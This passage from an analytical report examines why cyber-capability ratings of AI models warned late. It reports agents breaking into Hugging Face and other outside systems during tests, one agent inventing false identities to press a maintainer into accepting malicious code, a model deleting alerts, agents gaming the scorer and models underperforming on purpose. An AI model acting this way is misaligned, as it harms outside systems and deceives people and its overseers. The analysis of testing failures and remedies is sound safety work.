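where o is the chance that the test environment has a way out, t is the chance that the model goes beyond its instructions and takes it, and s is the chance that it then succeeds against a real target. Cyber ratings are about s. In ordinary misuse, the attacker supplies the intention, so ability is most of what a potential victim needs to know about. In a test, a highly able model is harmless to outsiders if t or o is zero.

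Neither has to be large. If p is one in 10,000, a developer that makes 20,000 independent runs has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) of at least one break-in. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them. Those runs were not independent, because an agent that found a way forward could tell the others.

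A model's tendency to exceed its instructions also depends heavily on the task and the set-up, even when its ability stays the same. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to take part. In OpenAI's experiments after the attack, the models' tendency to compromise systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

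An agent's tendency to cheat can also distort measurements of its ability. The agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on the test. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting anything, but did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check their method. The investigators understand that OpenAI had not built that check. Agents that submitted the flags could have passed, and their scores would have overstated their ability to write exploits.

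### The UK institute's runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different kind of incident, which took place between 25 and 28 July. Seven models attempted two cyber ranges in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

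In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed more cases on 4 August, the same day as AISI, and that some attempts to compromise outside systems had succeeded.

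The AISI incident does not strictly count as an event, since the agents did not get into anyone's system. It would also be hard to pair with a cyber rating, because the tactic that nearly worked was deceiving a stranger, and capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges hardly test that ability.

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But one Mythos 5 agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not all independent. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Mythos 5 is generally worse behaved than Sol.

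It is also unclear how well the agents understood the limits. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI acknowledges that it had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

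### Tests of whether models stay in scope

By the summer, testers had begun to directly measure models' tendency to break rules. On 21 July, AISI reported how often models cheated on its cyber evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. AISI's report came ten days after the attack on Hugging Face began, but four days before AISI's own agents went out of bounds.

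After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in products, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

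AISI's test of the pre-release Astra gave the opposite ranking. The test was a simulation in which the model could attack software outside the scope of its task. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally did this after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

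Astra often requested permission first, which the other two models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra was more careful than Sol in requesting permission, but it was also more likely to carry out the attack.

| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
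|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber evaluations | An attempt to cheat | 12.6% of tests | – |
| AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July | An unsanctioned action on the live internet | 1 of 35 runs | – |
| OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face attack | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | A completed attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

Sol's figures range from about 3% to 48%, so no single number describes its tendency to exceed instructions. Astra's results may conflict because OpenAI, which had just been through the Hugging Face attack, trained it to behave well in similar situations but not in AISI's. AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the gap between Astra and Sol could reflect a difference in skill rather than willingness. Either model may also have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers this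 possibility the main limitation of its results.

The zero in OpenAI's test is still a poor reason to trust Astra with an open connection, because the test covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, 79 days after the attack on Hugging Face began and two months after its own incident. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI had included the findings in the system card for the model's launch in early September, but that was still too late to warn of either incident. AISI had also drawn on what earlier models did in real incidents, so its test can only count as a warning of later ones.

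### Whether the testers should have been ready

Critics can argue that all the necessary information was public and nobody used it when setting up the tests. OpenAI had treated models as High since February, and its own framework requires it to guard against harmful behaviour by a High model before large-scale internal use. Its February system card described GPT-5.3-Codex exploiting faults in a test environment and deleting the alerts. On 23 March, 110 days before the attack on Hugging Face, AISI introduced a test of whether agents can break out of sandboxes. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found zero-days in every major operating system. After that, relying on one shared piece of software to keep capable models off the internet was optimistic.

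OpenAI also had more direct warning signs. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around the same time. Other agents used exposed credentials that day to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they did not need to stop it. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July after an outage and blocked the flaws they had found. They resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

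Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders who handle incidents did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages at the time. An earlier Critical rating would probably have made little difference to people who had already seen agents take over part of the test system.

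Measuring a model's full ability does not require giving it a route to strangers' computers. The testers' best defence is that they were trying to measure that ability, and doing so well means removing safeguards and allowing long runs, which makes a test more dangerous. But AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Its agents began their unsanctioned actions four days after AISI published its findings on cheating and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations.

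One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". It served as a warning to Anthropic and seems to have prompted more checking than the published ratings had.

The argument that testers ignored published warnings is therefore strong against AISI and OpenAI but weaker against Anthropic, whose models used a connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew was open. A higher estimate of Claude's hacking ability would not have revealed the mistake, although it would have been a good reason to check the connection before starting.

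## Finding out why a warning came late or had no effect

To find out why a warning came late or why nobody acted on it, an analyst can ask what single change would have made the difference. For example, if allowing the model more attempts would by itself have led the developer to raise the model's rating before the attack, then too few attempts were a cause. Nobody can rerun the past, so the analyst has to work out what evidence each possible cause would have left in test reports and incident accounts, and check whether it is there.

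It helps to establish early whether a clear warning came before the event. If one did, the problem lies with the people who could have acted on it. If none did, the problem is probably in the threshold or the tests. A case can have several causes, so evidence for one does not rule out the others. The analyst should also decide in advance what would count as evidence against each cause, because otherwise almost any cause can be made to fit almost any late warning.

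### A threshold meant for much worse attacks

If a threshold describes far more serious harm than early attackers cause, some real attacks should involve models that the developer had correctly placed below it. The 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations fits this pattern. Anthropic had reported only that its models lacked catastrophic capabilities, and the criminal's demands totalled at most $8.5 million.

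An attack that met the threshold's wording would count against this explanation, because the developer should then have rated the model as over the threshold. Another check is whether models cross milder thresholds sooner. The Frontier Model Forum lists several levels for Microsoft, including Medium and High. A model reaches Medium if it helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or spoofing by automating parts of the work, such as identifying targets. It reaches High only if it gives meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. If models reached Medium and High at almost the same time, the severity of the High threshold would explain little of the delay.

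Jackson and colleagues criticise the industry's thresholds for a different reason. Most, they say, are not based on specific threat models and have only weak links to evidence. They want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. A threshold set by the AI company Magic comes close to what they want. It describes an attacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, and a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This is easier to test than "significant" help, but it is set too high to have given earlier warning of the extortion campaign.

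### Attackers who spend more than testers

A model tested with too small a budget should do better when testers give it more tokens, more attempts or better tools, with the largest improvement on long tasks. AISI explains that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a model may fail those tasks only because the run was too short. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is 12 times the cap AISI uses when it calculates time horizons.

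AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. The Decoder reports that in AISI's work, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. Budgets above 10 million tokens therefore made no difference for most tasks, but the 8% may matter a great deal for a rating if they are the tasks that most resemble a full intrusion.

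Older tests were much more restrictive. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges and allowed it at most 30 commands on each, a limit that an attacker has no reason to follow. The model solved 11 of the challenges.

If a model's score stopped rising at a spending level well below an attacker's likely budget, that would count against this cause. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a good way to check, which is to take completed runs and work out what each model would have scored if its money had run out earlier. This compares different budgets using the same model and the same attempt. On the Cybench hacking tasks, success rose with spending, though very unevenly. On a test of defensive work, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. An analyst should therefore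 see how a particular model's score changes with spending before assuming that a larger budget would have changed its rating.

Testers also tend to leave out human help. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can understate the real risk if the model fails at something a person could easily fix. The operators of GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, fixed such failures by checking Claude's work and discarding passwords it had made up.

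### Hard puzzles and routine work

Attackers may gain more from running ordinary tools against many targets than from solving hard problems. If tests concentrate on hard problems, a model is likely to score low even if criminals and spies already find it useful. GTG-1002 fits this explanation, because most of its tools were common open-source programs.

Rodriguez and colleagues had reached a similar view before that campaign. They studied more than 12,000 instances of attackers trying to use AI, and concluded that current models mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. They also found that testers paid a lot of attention to exploiting flaws and often overlooked reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a compromised system. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in only 6.25% of their exploitation tests but 40% of their tests on avoiding detection and attribution, so a developer that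 tested only exploitation would have underestimated the model. However, it succeeded in just 11% of the tests on gathering information, which is also routine work.

A low score can make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges in a suite called FrontierCyber, or about 10%. Yet Irregular also concluded that the model could find and exploit serious zero-days in several real systems.

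This explanation would be weaker if attackers mainly used models for the difficult steps, as the criminals behind the zero-day exploit that Google announced in May 2026 probably did. The explanation would also be weaker if puzzle scores and usefulness to attackers rose together, since the scores would then show roughly when models became useful to attackers, despite measuring the wrong skill.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose instead measuring how much time and expertise the same representative set of attacks requires with each new model. Testers could then see that phishing or network exploration had become quicker or easier, even if no model had solved a harder puzzle. This method requires estimates of the time and expertise each stage of an attack took before AI, which the researchers acknowledge are subjective.

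### Models that improve after the test

A rating given at release can become outdated when the developer updates the model or when others build better tools for it. If this explains a late warning, the same model should score higher in later tests, and attackers should turn out to be using the newer version or tools. AISI saw something like this in spring 2026, when a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested a month earlier.

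Bengio and colleagues report that outside groups have used supporting software to get better hacking performance from some models than developers measured before release. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where one study would report a poor result and a later one would get a much better result from the model. It attributes the improvement to accumulated knowledge, extra effort or luck.

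Downloadable models raise a further problem because anyone can train them to stop refusing dangerous requests. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta rated its model's cyber risk "moderate". It acknowledged that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning (extra training to draw out harmful abilities) and said it planned to include this in future reports. The rating therefore doesn't cover versions that attackers may create by training the model further.

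OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, is a counterexample. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as good as they could make it at capture-the-flag challenges. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. Later tampering would therefore probably not have raised gpt-oss to High, at least with the methods available in 2025.

The extortion campaign also counts against this explanation. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, so nobody outside Anthropic had to build a new tool first.

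### Requiring every test to agree

A developer that raises a rating only when every test flags a model as dangerous will avoid many false alarms but raise some alarms late. Suppose a developer has three independent tests, each of which flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time.

The chance that all three tests detect a dangerous model is 0.8³, or about 51%. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. For a harmless model, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1³, or 0.1%, if all three tests must be positive, and 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, if one positive test is enough to raise the alarm.

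Suppose the developer tests 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous. If it raises an alarm only when all three tests flag a model, it catches about ten of the dangerous models and almost never flags a harmless one. If it raises an alarm when any one test flags a model, it catches nearly all 20 but also flags about 22 harmless models, so more than half of its alarms are false. If it requires at least two tests to flag a model, it catches about 18 dangerous models and wrongly flags about two harmless ones.

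Missed models delay the alarm. If all three tests must detect the danger, and the developer tests an equally dangerous model every seven weeks with the same chance of detection each time, the alarm takes an average of 1/0.512, or about 1.95, rounds. That puts it about 47 days after the first round on average. The average delay is about six days if two tests are enough, and less than a day if one is.

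Real tests are rarely independent. The same team often runs them with the same software, and if that software works poorly with a model, every score will be too low. Suppose the software works well with 80% of dangerous models, and each test detects 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. Each test still detects 80% of dangerous models overall.

False alarms can also have a shared cause. Suppose 10% of harmless models were trained on solutions to the challenges. If each test wrongly flags 55% of these models and 5% of other harmless models, its overall false-alarm rate is still 10%.

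| Rule for raising the alarm | Dangerous models detected, independent tests | Harmless models flagged, independent tests | Dangerous models detected, related tests | Harmless models flagged, related tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tests | 51% | 0.1% | 69% | 1.7% |
| At least two | 90% | 2.8% | 82% | 6.4% |
| Any one | 99% | 27% | 90% | 22% |

When tests share weaknesses, the choice of rule matters less. If the tests always agreed, every rule would detect 80% of dangerous models and flag 10% of harmless ones. A fourth test with the same software would then add little, and the developer would do better to have another team repeat one of the existing tests with different tools.

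The calculation assumes that all three tests are imperfect measures of the same danger. OpenAI instead uses its three tests to look for separate skills, and considers all of them necessary for attacks that cause severe harm. If that is right, a model that lacks one skill is less dangerous, and it is sensible to require a pass on all three tests. But a milder attack may not need all three skills. GTG-1002 succeeded against several organisations with a model that was not consistent.

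If the rule delayed a rating, some model should have passed part of the tests well before the rating changed. There is some evidence of this at OpenAI, where GPT-5.2-Codex did as well on the capture-the-flag tasks in December 2025 as the model that OpenAI treated as High in February. If those tasks alone had been enough for a High rating, OpenAI might have raised its rating 49 days sooner. That would still have been at least 94 days after GTG-1002 began, so the rule can explain only part of the lag unless an even earlier model had passed one of the tests. If models tended to pass all the tests at about the same time, that would be evidence against the rule having caused any delay.

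### A warning that nobody had to act on

Sometimes the tests worked and the warning came in time, but nobody had a duty to respond. In such a case, an analyst would expect to find a clear warning from before the event, evidence that the people who could have acted knew about it, and no rule requiring them to act.

The warnings of 2025 mostly left readers to decide whether to act. In December, OpenAI forecast that its coming models might reach the "High" level of cyber capability. The head of the security company ThreatAware responded by stressing basic protections, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The advice was sound, but companies did not have to follow it.

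A developer's safety framework creates duties, but the developer sets them itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not increase.

Bengio and colleagues explain that voluntary duties may be weak because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a premature release falls on other people. They also report that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

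Evidence that people acted without being required to would count against this explanation. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly because of its test results, although no outsider had forced it to. The explanation also fails if a duty to act would have made no difference. For example, a duty to respond to high cyber scores might not have stopped Anthropic's models from breaking into real organisations during tests, because Anthropic did not know the models were online.

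AISI's incident in July 2026 is another poor fit, because AISI could have cut its agents off from the open internet without anyone's permission but was too slow to apply its own findings.

### Why tests can also overstate risk

Everything so far assumes that the tests gave too little warning, but sceptics can reply that tests often exaggerate what a model could do to a real target. Many simulated networks have no defenders, and challenge designers make sure that there is a flaw to find. Bengio and colleagues add that models that do well with access to a program's source code do not reliably do as well without it, and attackers often don't have it. They also describe an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a competition for secondary-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

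Both errors can affect the same score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), written by the model's developer, says that better supporting software would probably have raised Beam's score on 50 challenges supplied by Irregular. It also says that the challenges are only a rough guide to real attacks, which are less clearly defined and meet active defenders. The software's limits make the score too low as a measure of danger, while the clearer tasks and lack of active defenders make it too high.

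Which error is larger depends on the attacker. Suppose a model completes a simulated intrusion in 60% of attempts, and real defenders would stop 70% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A spy who gets one attempt at a particular company has only an 18% chance of getting in, so the test greatly overstates the risk. A criminal who tries ten similar companies has about an 86% chance (1 − 0.82¹⁰) of getting into at least one, if the attempts are independent, so the test understates the risk to those companies as a group.

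The Frontier Model Forum also recognises errors in both directions. It notes that models may have seen test solutions in training, which inflates their scores, and that a test on which every model does well can no longer show improvement. It recommends basing decisions on many kinds of evidence, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination proves that a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments, so a low score could come from a model that was able to do better.

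Some evidence that tests overstate risk soon went out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, and that models could not reliably carry out long attacks. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

Sceptics also suspect that developers gain from sounding alarmed. A frightening rating attracts attention and makes a product look powerful, and it may encourage rules that burden smaller competitors. Outside evaluators can have similar interests. *AI Security Priorities* has three co-authors who work for Irregular, which sells tests to developers and governments, and it discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. The paper went through an independent review for this reason.

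But developers also have reasons to play down a danger. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model it rates High, and a Critical rating can halt development. It is therefore hard to tell from motive alone whether a developer is overstating or understating the danger. Checking whether outside testers get similar results is more useful, and the record is mixed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which agrees with OpenAI's greater concern about Astra. But in November 2025, Irregular found none of the progress that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

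### What the proposed remedies could fix

Lower thresholds would give earlier warnings of milder attacks, but also more false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers already have tiers that trigger safeguards well before a risk becomes intolerable. A developer could also keep requiring every test to agree but lower each test's pass mark. If each of the three independent tests then detected 90% of dangerous models and flagged 20% of harmless ones, the developer would detect 73% of dangerous models instead of 51%, while still wrongly flagging only 0.8% of harmless ones. But an early alert achieves little unless the developer has decided beforehand how to respond.

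Jackson and colleagues propose combining evidence in a Bayesian network instead of requiring a fixed number of passes. Each factor in an attack has a probability that depends on other factors, so a new test result or incident changes the estimated risk. Unlike a simple count of passes, the network can account for tests that share a weakness. They worked through an example for phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold. The estimates would also depend heavily on the probabilities that experts supplied.

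Repeated testing after release would account for updates and better tools. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test a model's abilities before adding safeguards and again as close to release as possible. It recommends monitoring the safeguards after release. A developer could also retest a model's abilities whenever it ships an important update or someone publishes a much better attack framework. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* suggests sharing the work by having teams compete to get the best performance from a model, which the researchers tried in two hacking competitions. A developer couldn't withdraw a downloadable model after a bad result, but defenders could still prepare.

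More realistic test environments would mainly reduce the risk of overstating a model's ability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces an open set of tests with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The researchers argue that new dangers are hard to notice early without such tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls for tests of how models adapt to defensive countermeasures. It expands a set of attack environments to 32 and adds exercises in which one side attacks a system while the other strengthens it.

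However, adding defenders could delay warnings, because a model that fails against a good security team may still be able to break into a small firm that has none. Testers should run the same range with and without defenders and publish both results. If the range is open, future models may also learn the solutions in training. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this by using unpublished challenges, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

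Incident reports would show testers which abilities attackers actually use. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing incidents and threat information second among its proposals for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should use such reports to update their assumptions about attackers, but warns that legal limits, privacy and commercial secrecy make sharing difficult.

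OpenAI did some of this in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's early results for Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. OpenAI might have been able to do this sooner by using another company's incident, because Anthropic had already described GTG-1002 when OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High.

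This kind of feedback can help only after at least one attack has come to light. It works best if the report of the attack names the model version and describes the attacker's tools, budget and human help. Testers could then recreate those conditions and find out how the model would have scored on their evaluation.
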